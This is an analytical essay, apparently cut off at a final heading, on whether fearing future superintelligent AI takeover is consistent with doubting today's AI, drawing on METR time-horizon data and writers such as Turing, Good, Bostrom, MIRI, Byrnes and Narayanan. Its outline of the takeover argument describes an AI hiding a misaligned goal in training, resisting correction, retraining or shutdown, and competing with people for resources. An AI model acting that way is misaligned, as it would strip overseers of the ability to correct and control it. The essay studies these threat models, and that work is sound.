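# Whether Fear of Future Superintelligence Is Compatible with Scepticism about Current AI

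## The two positions and the contradiction alleged between them

Some researchers warn that people may one day build artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than themselves, and that such systems could gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, an outcome they call AI takeover. Other people, including some researchers, hold that companies and journalists oversell the AI that exists now. Commentators often place these two opinions at opposite ends of a scale from belief in AI to doubt about it, so that anyone who accepts the first has to give up the second. This charge of contradiction depends on a few technical words that people use loosely.

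### The basic terms

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that engineers train to predict text and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT runs on one. Jakub Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that engineers arrange billions of numbers into repetitive mathematical structures, then refine those numbers by running fairly simple optimisation algorithms over trillions of words for months. The final numbers, called weights, determine how the model behaves. Although a programmer can read ordinary software line by line, nobody can look at 500 billion weights and work out what behaviour they produce.

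Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. In a 2014 chapter on the ethics of AI, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known writers on AI takeover, described the term as an emerging name for "real" AI, rather than programs that only play chess. They wrote that nearly all AI professionals agreed that the AI systems of the time fell short of human abilities in some critical way. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

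Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, divides this work into two tasks in *The Problem*, a statement of its views. Developers must pick the right goal and get that goal, or any chosen goal, into the system. MIRI's researchers think nobody knows how to do either for a superintelligence, and they consider the second task the more fundamental difficulty.

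### The worry about takeover, from Turing to 2025

The worry that machines will take over predates the computer. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would rule the world and recommended destroying all of them. Karina Vold and Daniel Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, say the worry moved out of fiction in the mid-twentieth century, with the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk on a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing argued that once machine thinking had begun, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another of Turing's warnings from the same year. Even if people could keep the machines in their place by cutting the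 power at strategic moments, Turing thought, the species ought to feel "greatly humbled".

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), discussed learning machines that were still modest. They could beat their programmer at checkers after ten to twenty hours of play, and they played a fair amateur game of chess. Wiener expected the brain to stay ahead at some level "for a long time at least". But he worried that a machine may act too fast for its operators to follow, so that they understand what it is doing only after the damage is done. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded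 that people who build such machines had better be sure that the purpose they put in is the one they really want.

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism that later writers rely on most. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was hopeful as well as wary, and the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He returned to the danger five years later, in a passage reprinted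 in Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). Good wrote that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon was small, the consequences would be so enormous that it was "not too early to entertain the possibility". He also doubted that an off switch would help, since the machine could recommend its own operators and later have robots replace them.

Academics then wrote little on the subject for decades, as Vold and Harris note. Bostrom, a philosopher, did much to change that with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, brought the argument to a wide public in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect everyone to die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, and they call for a halt to the research that could lead to one.

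### The argument in outline

The case has three parts. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini review it carefully in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), where they call it the Problem of Power-Seeking. MIRI gives a blunter version.

AI companies are openly trying to build systems that can do any intellectual work a person can do, and MIRI sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level. The program AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the board game Go and within three days could beat any human player. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire.

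The next concern is that AI systems could develop goals nobody intended. In MIRI's usage, a system has a goal if it persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a particular long-term outcome, whether or not it has feelings. The chess program Stockfish does this when it adapts to every obstacle on the way to checkmate. Companies want systems like that because long and difficult tasks need persistence. But training rewards behaviour that looks right, and a system can behave well in training while its goal is something else. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproducing and left them with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a fair guide to good food before junk food existed, but it no longer is.

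The last part is loss of control. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and if people don't switch it off or retrain it. Very different goals therefore lead to the same intermediate steps, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. So a capable system with the wrong goal would tend to resist correction and compete with people for resources, and if it were far more capable than they are, it would win. The argument also needs what Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Otherwise a superintelligence might work out what is right and do it.

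MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not step in soon and forcefully. Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. That confidence seems premature to Kraus. Evolution, unlike AI development, had no engineers who could pause it, run tests and make changes. Intelligence is also different from power, and a superintelligence might face billions of people, and other AI systems, with an interest in stopping it. Kraus thinks it is equally premature for sceptics to declare victory.

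### The critics of oversold AI

In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society, reviewed the idea of an intelligence explosion and reported "overall skepticism" about it and about any large-scale loss of control. Roman Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) lists the objections then in circulation, including that superintelligence is too far off to bother with, that no obvious path leads to AGI from current AI, and that superintelligence is impossible. The list is useful, although Yampolskiy is not neutral and likens some of the sceptics to people who deny climate change. A second survey, also titled *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy 2023), quotes the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared safety work on AGI to engineering airbags "before we've thought of the idea of cars".

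After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, a different sort of criticism became prominent, aimed at the product on sale. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are among the leading critics of this kind. According to the publisher's description of their book *The AI Con* (2025), AI will not take over the world, and fears that it will are symptoms of corporate hype. Other critics make the same charge, as in New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*. "AI is oversold" thus covers several doubts, about present performance, the method, the timing, the impact on the world and the possibility of superintelligence.

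All of them now have to account for how capable AI has become by December 2026. In November a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In the takeover story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the ability to solve this same problem marks the fictional AI as superhuman. Earlier in the year AI produced a computer-checked solution to another of the Millennium Prize problems, and AI systems found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. The evaluation group METR measures how long a software task the best systems can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled human would need. That length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and closer to every three or four months since 2024. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), who assembles this record in *The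 Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, is himself sceptical about how fast and how far AI will transform the world, but he objects to critics who still dismiss the systems as fancy auto-complete.

### The alleged contradiction

The computer scientist Cal Newport made one of the clearest statements of the charge in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, written shortly after the journalist Ezra Klein had interviewed Yudkowsky about the book. Newport was astonished that Yudkowsky went straight to the dangers of superintelligence without explaining how anyone would build it. He imagines a speaker at a bioethics conference who lectures for an hour on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would want to know why the speaker thinks anyone is about to clone a dinosaur, and without a good answer they would laugh him out of the room. Newport believed that AI progress was stalling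 well short of superintelligence, and that the best coding models struggled to get beyond simple demonstrations. The results of 2026 have made his remark about coding out of date, but his demand for a credible route to superintelligence is a separate matter.

According to Andrew Stiefel's *Weighing in on AI Hype and Risk*, the technology journalist Casey Newton divided critics of AI into people who think "AI is fake and sucks" and people who think "AI is real and dangerous". This division suggests the same opposition. If it were exhaustive, nobody could belong to both camps, but Stiefel and other critics found it reductive.

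Put as an argument, the charge runs like this:

1. Fear of takeover rests on the belief that today's AI is on course for superintelligence.
2. The sceptic denies that today's AI is on course for superintelligence.
3. So nobody can consistently hold both views.

The conclusion follows only if "rests on" means "requires". If the first premise said only that most people who fear takeover came to fear it by watching chatbots improve, a sceptic could consistently fear takeover for some other reason. Newport's account of the movement suggests this weaker reading. He writes that before ChatGPT, people like Yudkowsky and Bostrom asked what would happen *if* superintelligence arrived, and only afterwards began to ask what would happen *when* it did.

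The second premise is true of the sceptics the argument is about, though a critic who complains only that chatbots make mistakes is not committed to it. The dispute is over the first premise, and both sides can find support in the writings of people who fear superintelligence. MIRI states that recent progress seems to have brought human-level AI within reach, and that its researchers would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. Williams summarises the common outlook among people who work on AI safety in three claims, each containing the word "imminent": AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after that. Someone who fears takeover for those reasons seems to need a high opinion of where today's AI is heading.

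Yet Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares are not concerned about any existing system and spend little time on forecasts; they insist only that somebody will build superintelligence at some point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* is unclear about whether the fear depends on AGI being near. It says that the argument for extinction seems to involve the view that technology is close to AGI, but a few paragraphs later it says that whether the catastrophe comes in 3 years, 30 or 3000 "does not really matter".

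One reader who commented under Newport's essay rejected the first premise. He described himself as an "LLM-skeptical superintelligence safety researcher", which would be a contradiction if the argument above were right. He agreed with Newport that language models are not part of the path to superintelligence and that superintelligence will not arrive within five years. He then changed the dinosaur story. In his version, tens of thousands of experts are spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and the doubters among them think it will take 15 years while the enthusiasts say five. He argued that a talk about fences would then be sensible.

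### The same charge in reverse

Defenders of AI make the reverse accusation against its harshest critics. *"The AI Con" Con*, a blogger's hostile review of Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con*, summarises their thesis as the claim that AI is "mostly useless" and yet has a "massive downside". The publisher's description of the book does call AI products in medicine, education and policing both "ineffective" and "dangerous". In 2023 the writer Baldur Bjarnason attributed a similar view to Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others, namely that language models cannot do most of what their promoters promise and that the fluent text they can produce does more harm than good.

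Some critics don't call AI useless. Molly White, in *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?*, grants that the tools are "kind of useful" but doubts that this justifies the harm, and these views don't appear to conflict. Critics who call AI both useless and very harmful contradict themselves only if a technology has to work well before it can do great damage, which they deny.

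## Five different doubts about current AI

People who say that companies oversell AI may mean any of five things. Performance doubt is the view that present systems do less, or do it less reliably, than their promoters claim. Method doubt is the view that language models lack something essential and will not become AGI. Timing doubt is the view that superintelligence is at least decades away. Impact doubt is the view that even very capable AI will change the world slowly and have limited power in it. Possibility doubt is the view that nobody can build superintelligence, or that the idea makes no sense. The results of 2026 are much more relevant to some of these views than to others, and accepting one rarely commits a person to the next.

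### Performance doubt

The simplest doubt, that AI systems can't do hard things, has become harder to defend over the past year. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments for itself. People could solve every environment, but the best AI systems scored under 1%. According to a reader's comment under Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the best models had solved the test by the autumn.

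The task lengths that METR measures, called time horizons, also rose steeply. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the horizon at up to 27 hours for public models, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It was doubling about every 3.6 months.

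Better-informed doubters accept these results but question how far they carry over to ordinary work. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The technique suits problems whose answers a computer can check, but it is much harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new direction for research. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that the speed-up might not extend to other areas.

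METR's November report also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives the results. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving here too. METR rates the newest models' work on evaluation design "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

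According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found a similar gap, reporting in November that its models do worse on the real tasks its employees assign than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. People disagree about how to interpret the difference.

The writer Ramez Naam makes a detailed case from company data of this kind in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compares what OpenAI and Google report about AI's work inside their offices with forecasts extrapolated from METR's chart, requiring 80% success instead of 50%. For the same models, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. For the strongest models of early September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, which he put at 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI, implying an estimate of about 12 minutes.

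Some of this gap comes from the extrapolation rather than METR's measurements, because METR's 27 hours is for 50% success, and a system's horizon at 80% success is always shorter. Naam also discusses the objections that Anthropic, which publishes less of this data, may be well ahead of its rivals, and that some of the tasks in the companies' records may be impossible. Still, a tool that fails one time in five on 12-minute jobs is far less capable than advertised.

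The time-horizon measure has its own problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and then get steadily harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a reason to be wary of the early parts of METR's curve, but it also means that the recent doublings, at lengths of many hours, were the difficult kind. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation he tried, so the estimated pace of improvement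 is more reliable than any particular horizon.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the hardest single result for a performance doubter to explain. Levent Alpöge, the mathematician who worked with Claude, announced it on 20 November along with millions of lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. Two days later, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a prominent critic of language models, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but objected to the idea that AI had produced it alone. Alpöge guided the work for months, and Marcus believes current AI could not have done it without him. The work also relied on Lean and on mathlib,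 a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people built over years and that has no equivalent in medicine, business or robotics. The result reminded Marcus of the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 but turned out to have little other use.

Marcus is right that a proof produced with an expert's guidance doesn't show that AGI has arrived. His point about mathlib also agrees with what METR and Epoch AI found about checkable work. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers questions on almost any subject. His reply also concedes a lot, since his complaint is now that AI needs a brilliant mathematician's help to settle the most famous open problem in mathematics.

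Performance doubt doesn't require doubt about the method. A manager who reads Naam's figures might decide that agents are too unreliable to trust with half a day's work. The same manager might also notice how fast METR's time horizons are growing and expect more of the same training to fix the problem.

### Method doubt

Steven Byrnes, a full-time AI safety researcher, is a clear example of a method doubter. His *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023) describes two reasons to think language models will fall short of AI that would radically change the world. The theoretical reason is that engineers haven't built these models in the right way to do some of what such an AI would have to do. The empirical reason combines how unimpressive present models are with a guess that the world will run out of data or computing power before they become good enough.

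The empirical case for method doubt has weakened badly since 2023. In June 2026 Byrnes added a correction to his essay, saying he stood by it but regretted the word "plateau". He gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. The 2026 version easily beats the 2024 version, which easily beats the 2023 version, but nobody thinks a chess program will take over the world. On a test that is half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, Stockfish would stay at 50% however well it played. Byrnes now says method doubters believe that language models may keep improving at some things but will always be bad at others, and that those others are important enough to keep the models from transforming the world.

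This position is better because rising scores no longer refute it, but it is also harder to test. Byrnes won't say in public what he thinks is missing, since he fears that a correct answer would help somebody build dangerous AI sooner. He did give a hint in a 2023 comment under the essay, where he wrote that he had come to think reinforcement learning was necessary for dangerous levels of ability. He argued that the brain relies on it throughout, whereas chatbot developers at the time used it only for finishing touches. Other method doubters point out that a child can pick up a new idea from one or two examples, while a language model trains on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes.

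Developers have since made reinforcement learning a much larger part of training, so it is less clear what counts as the method. One reader of Byrnes's essay had already separated several claims that people run together. For example, the present design may never reach AGI at any size, though the same network would if it trained on something other than text. Or a language model might reach AGI with a different kind of network. A 2026 system that trained for months on coding problems after training on internet text may already be outside what a doubter had in mind in 2023. If developers keep adding the missing parts and still call the result a language model, the doubter could be right about language models but wrong about the products that carry the name.

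The evidence on judgement comes closest to testing the revised view. If language models will always lack good judgement, their designs for evaluations should have stayed poor. Instead, the designs went from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it within a year. This counts somewhat against the doubt, though METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. ARC-AGI-3 also counts against it, at least for doubters who thought language models could not cope with anything unfamiliar.

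Newport, who used a cloned dinosaur to illustrate the charge of contradiction, also doubts the method. He wrote that making language models bigger would not be nearly enough and that superintelligence, if anyone can build it, is "many, many key technical innovations away". He suggests the wait will be long. Byrnes also doubts the method, but he does not conclude that superintelligence is far off, and he remains worried about takeover. He thinks 10 or 20 years is ample time to invent a new technique, develop it and scale it up, given how different the field looked 10 or 20 years ago. He wrote that people who doubt the method could be confident in 2023 that nothing transformative would arrive that year, but should have been less confident about each later year.

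### Timing doubt

Newport thinks many innovations are still missing, which is one reason to expect superintelligence to be decades away, though he gives no date. Williams describes a more general reason, which he calls default scepticism: extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and few claims are more extraordinary than that the largest and fastest transformation in history will happen within a few years. A forecaster who knew nothing else about AI would do well to predict that it won't.

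But forecasters who reason this way have a poor record on AI. Williams notes that in a 2022 tournament, a group of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A system did so in July 2025. One miss doesn't prove much, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times, but it does shift the odds between rival forecasters. If another forecaster had given the same event an even chance, the odds favouring that forecaster over the superforecasters should rise by a factor of about 22 (50 divided by 2.3). Williams contrasts the superforecasters' record with that of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whose 2021 scenario of AI development up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well.

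People close to the measurements have also guessed too low. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. A new model soon reached about 12. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative, though the margin of error on the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's later figure of 27 hours comes from a different set of tasks, so it can't show whether 24 was too low.

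Extrapolating the trend shows why some people expect so much so soon. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would rise from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months, by the autumn of 2028. If it doubled every seven months, the average since 2019, it would take until the middle of 2030. A year-long coding project with a checkable result is only one kind of work, so neither date is a forecast of superintelligence.

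Some forecasters go further. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed things down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would sooner lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo, a co-author and the most bullish of the group, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. What moved them was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stressed another of its findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI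 in 2027*, pointed out that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems.)

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR's researchers say much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A doubling inside one company over about a year is also weak evidence for a claim about what comes after. The disagreement between timing doubters and Lifland's group is largely about whether AI research will speed itself up. Timing doubt is still a reasonable view in December 2026, but it is much harder to hold with confidence than it was in 2022.

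Someone can have timing doubt without impact doubt. Byrnes gives the example of Sarah Constantin, who wrote an essay on why she was not an "AI doomer". She agreed that AGI is possible, that it would kill everyone by default and that giving it human values is difficult and perhaps impossible. She disagreed only with the claim that this would happen soon, through bigger language models.

### Impact doubt

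The best-known statement of impact doubt is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The word "normal" is misleading, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They argue that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they reject the tendency they see among both optimists and pessimists to treat it as something like a separate species.

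Their argument relies on the gap between what a technology can do in the laboratory and what it changes in the world. With electricity, scientists first had to discover the principles. Engineers then had to turn them into useful products, and businesses had to buy the products and rearrange their work around them. The later steps took decades. A better AI model speeds up the first step but does little about regulation, habits, liability or the time an organisation needs to learn what the model is good for. The technology scholar Lee Vinsel sees the same pattern with generative AI. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk to historians, he said that people were adopting it in the most normal way imaginable.

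Impact doubt doesn't depend on AI being bad at things. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, some of them became more receptive to the idea that AI is a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told them that they may have misunderstood the thesis. The thesis is about what happens after a capability exists, so how well a product performs neither confirms nor refutes it.

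The Riemann proof is a minor example of a large advance in ability with little immediate effect. Marcus pointed out that it hardly moved Anthropic's share price in after-hours trading. He quoted Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who said that solving an old problem in pure mathematics does not immediately raise the company's profit margins. The share price just after the news is weak evidence of the proof's long-run effect, but Narayanan and Kapoor would expect such a delay.

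A defender of rapid change can answer that the delays come from people and will shrink as AI takes over their share of the work. theahura (2026) makes this argument in the blog post *AI is not a normal technology*. He thinks the debate comes down to whether AI can keep acquiring abilities until it covers everything people do, and he sees no task as safe. Companies can pay workers to record themselves doing a job, then train the next model on the recordings. He may well be right about ability, but he doesn't address the time that customers, courts and regulators take, or whether they would agree to hand over the work at all.

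In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and named recursive self-improvement as a candidate. He takes that possibility seriously but is "not particularly losing sleep over it", because he thinks no laboratory milestone can suddenly put everyone out of work. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published four months later, suggests that this exception deserves more attention than exceptions usually get, though it doesn't show that the discontinuity has arrived.

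Narayanan told the same audience that he and Kapoor are "not AI skeptics", and that they expect a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution. He ended by describing a future in which people and AI reach a "co-superintelligence" together. He could hold all these views and still think a machine could match or surpass a human mind.

### Possibility doubt

Newport comes close to possibility doubt when he writes of superintelligent machines that "we don't even know if they're possible". He is saying that the question is open, which is fair. A reader who replied to his essay went further and declared such machines impossible by any definition, using an argument that the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose made famous.

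The Lucas–Penrose argument starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Gödel showed that for any consistent set of axioms and mechanical rules rich enough for arithmetic, one can construct a true statement that the rules can never prove. A computer program works by mechanical rules, so every program that proves theorems has such a statement. Lucas and Penrose argued that a human mathematician, looking at the program from outside, can see that the statement is true. They concluded that the human mind can do something no program can.

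The usual reply is that the mathematician knows the statement is true only if she knows that the rules are consistent, and for a very complicated program she has no way of knowing that. The program can often prove that *if* its rules are consistent, the statement is true, so she and the program are in much the same position. Even if the argument worked, it would show only that every machine has blind spots in logic. A machine could have them and still outdo people at science, business and persuasion.

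Newport's reader also objected to the concept of superintelligence. If a superintelligence never makes mistakes, he reasoned, it can't exist, because there are questions no machine can answer. If it makes mistakes but fewer than people do, it should only be called AGI. This argument depends on his choice of definitions. Superintelligence in the usual sense doesn't require infallibility, just as a chess grandmaster can be far better than a beginner and still lose a game now and then.

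The human brain counts against all of this. It is a physical object that has general intelligence and runs on about as much power as a dim light bulb, so general intelligence is possible. Byrnes calls the brain an existence proof in a footnote to his essay. He argues that engineers will eventually be able to run brain-like algorithms on computer chips, and that the resulting systems could be as insightful as any person, think 100 times faster and exist in trillions of copies. He estimates that the brain's calculations need less computing power than a single good graphics chip provides.

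The proof has two gaps. The brain shows only that matter can be as intelligent as a human, so going beyond human intelligence requires the further step about speed and numbers. Someone who agrees with Penrose can also deny the first step by holding that the brain uses physical processes no computer could imitate. But no experiment has established that such processes play any part in thinking, so the doubter has to rely on undiscovered physics to rule the machine out. Possibility doubt has become the least defensible of the five, at least as a confident claim.

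It is also the least independent doubt, because someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible must also think that it won't arrive soon. But they can still admire current AI. Newport's reader said he was in awe of what researchers had achieved since 2023 and looked forward to a lot more of it.

### Doubting the direction and doubting the speed

Williams proposes sorting doubts like these by splitting each of the three "imminent" claims he attributes to people in AI safety into two parts, one about where AI is going and one about how fast and how far it will get. People can reject the second part without rejecting the first. They might agree that AI will do more and more AI research but expect this to speed up progress only modestly, over decades.

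He calls his own position "responsible AI scepticism" and counts the psychologist Steven Pinker, Krier and Narayanan among its holders. (Narayanan has said he is not a sceptic, which suggests that the label is not very informative.) A responsible sceptic admits that AI is improving quickly, doesn't confidently predict that progress is about to stop, and doesn't assume that human abilities rest on some mystery that machines could never reproduce. Such a sceptic still expects self-improvement to be slower, superintelligence to be more uneven and less powerful, and change to be more gradual than enthusiasts do.

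Williams finds this scepticism attractive but knows of no conclusive argument for it, so sceptics have to allow that the enthusiasts might be right. He thinks that possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. The best sceptical arguments are also compatible with the enthusiasts' view of where AI is going. Timing doubt and impact doubt, as most people hold them, concern speed and scale. Byrnes shares the enthusiasts' view of the direction but disagrees about which technology will take AI there. Only possibility doubt flatly contradicts that view, and it has the weakest support.

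The distinction is less clear when it comes to scale. Suppose that AI ends up far better than people at mathematics and programming but never learns to run a long campaign against human opposition. Williams would class this as "more uneven and less powerful", a disagreement of degree. But for someone who fears a takeover, it would determine whether the AI was dangerous or just a very capable tool.

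## What a warning about superintelligence asserts

Warnings about superintelligence vary as much as doubts about current AI do. Some people who give them are predicting the next few years, while others are only describing what would happen if somebody built a certain kind of machine. People give at least four different warnings, and accepting some of them requires believing much more than accepting others.

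### Four warnings

The conditional warning is that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe if anyone built it. It includes no prediction that anyone will. Similarly, an engineer can say that a proposed bridge would collapse under traffic without predicting that the town will build it.

The eventual warning is that superintelligence is dangerous and somebody will build it sooner or later. Yudkowsky and Soares take this position when they decline to spend much time on dates. The decades warning is that superintelligence is dangerous and may well arrive within the next few decades. The years warning is that it is dangerous and coming within a few years. Lifland and his fellow forecasters, who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, are close to this warning.

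People often give several of these warnings at once, but they can be separated. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives a version of the power-seeking argument whose core includes no date, and he doesn't think it depends on a sudden leap in ability. His full argument does include a date, since its first premise is that building the relevant AI systems will be possible and affordable by 2070. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his premises in a table that lists timelines separately from capability, misalignment and power-seeking. Someone who rejects the date can remove that line and keep the others, which leaves roughly the conditional warning.

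In some warnings, the date of superintelligence matters only relative to the date of another event. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), people who predict catastrophe most often do so because they expect developers to deploy superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment. A person could believe this and still think superintelligence is 80 years away, if they think alignment will take 100.

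### Which doubts contradict which warnings

The table compares the four warnings with the five doubts. "Strained" means a warning and a doubt can both be true, but only given a further assumption that a reasonable person might reject.

| | Conditional warning | Eventual warning | Decades warning | Years warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Performance doubt** | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | Strained |
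| **Method doubt** | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | Strained |
| **Timing doubt** | Compatible | Compatible | Strained | Contradictory: it can't be both a few years away and at least decades away |
| **Impact doubt** | Contradictory: an AI with limited power could not take control | Contradictory: superintelligence would arrive but could not take control | Contradictory: arrival within decades would not give it the power to take control | Contradictory: it would lack the power, and change would be too slow |
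| **Possibility doubt** | Compatible | Contradictory: nobody will build what nobody can build | Contradictory: an impossible machine has no chance of arriving by any date | Contradictory: an impossible machine can't be on its way |

A performance doubter who gives the years warning has to believe that the faults of present systems will disappear very quickly. METR's time horizons offer some support for that, so the combination is awkward but not absurd. A method doubter has to believe that someone will find the missing technique and scale it up within the same few years. Byrnes thinks an obscure technique could become superhuman across the board perhaps two years after most people first hear of it. But in the same forum discussion he said he expects real AGI to be more than ten years away, so he doesn't give the years warning himself.

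Some people who doubt that superintelligence is near can still accept a warning that it may arrive within decades. Someone who expects it in about 2060 can hold both views, while someone who is sure that it won't arrive before 2150 can hold only the first. The label "sceptic" obscures this difference. In reply to a person who thought AGI might well be 30 years off, Byrnes pointed out that anybody who gave even odds to an alien invasion in their lifetime would not call themselves an "alien invasion risk skeptic".

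The row for impact doubt depends on how far the doubt extends. Doubt that covers superintelligence itself contradicts every warning. Some impact doubters may mean only the systems that companies are likely to sell in the coming decades, and for them, combining the doubt with a warning is strained rather than contradictory. Narayanan, for instance, makes an exception for recursive self-improvement, which leaves him some room to accept the conditional warning.

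Someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible can still accept the conditional warning that it would be dangerous if built, but accepting it gives them little reason to act. Similarly, a physicist can agree that a perpetual motion machine would ruin the oil companies and still see no reason to sell her oil shares, because she thinks no such machine can be built. If the doubter thinks the idea of superintelligence is incoherent, it isn't even clear what they would be agreeing to.

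So some pairs of views do contradict each other, such as expecting superintelligence in three years and thinking it is at least decades away. But the doubts people voice most often about today's AI, that it is unreliable or that language models are a dead end, don't contradict any of the four warnings.

### How a doubter can be more afraid than an enthusiast

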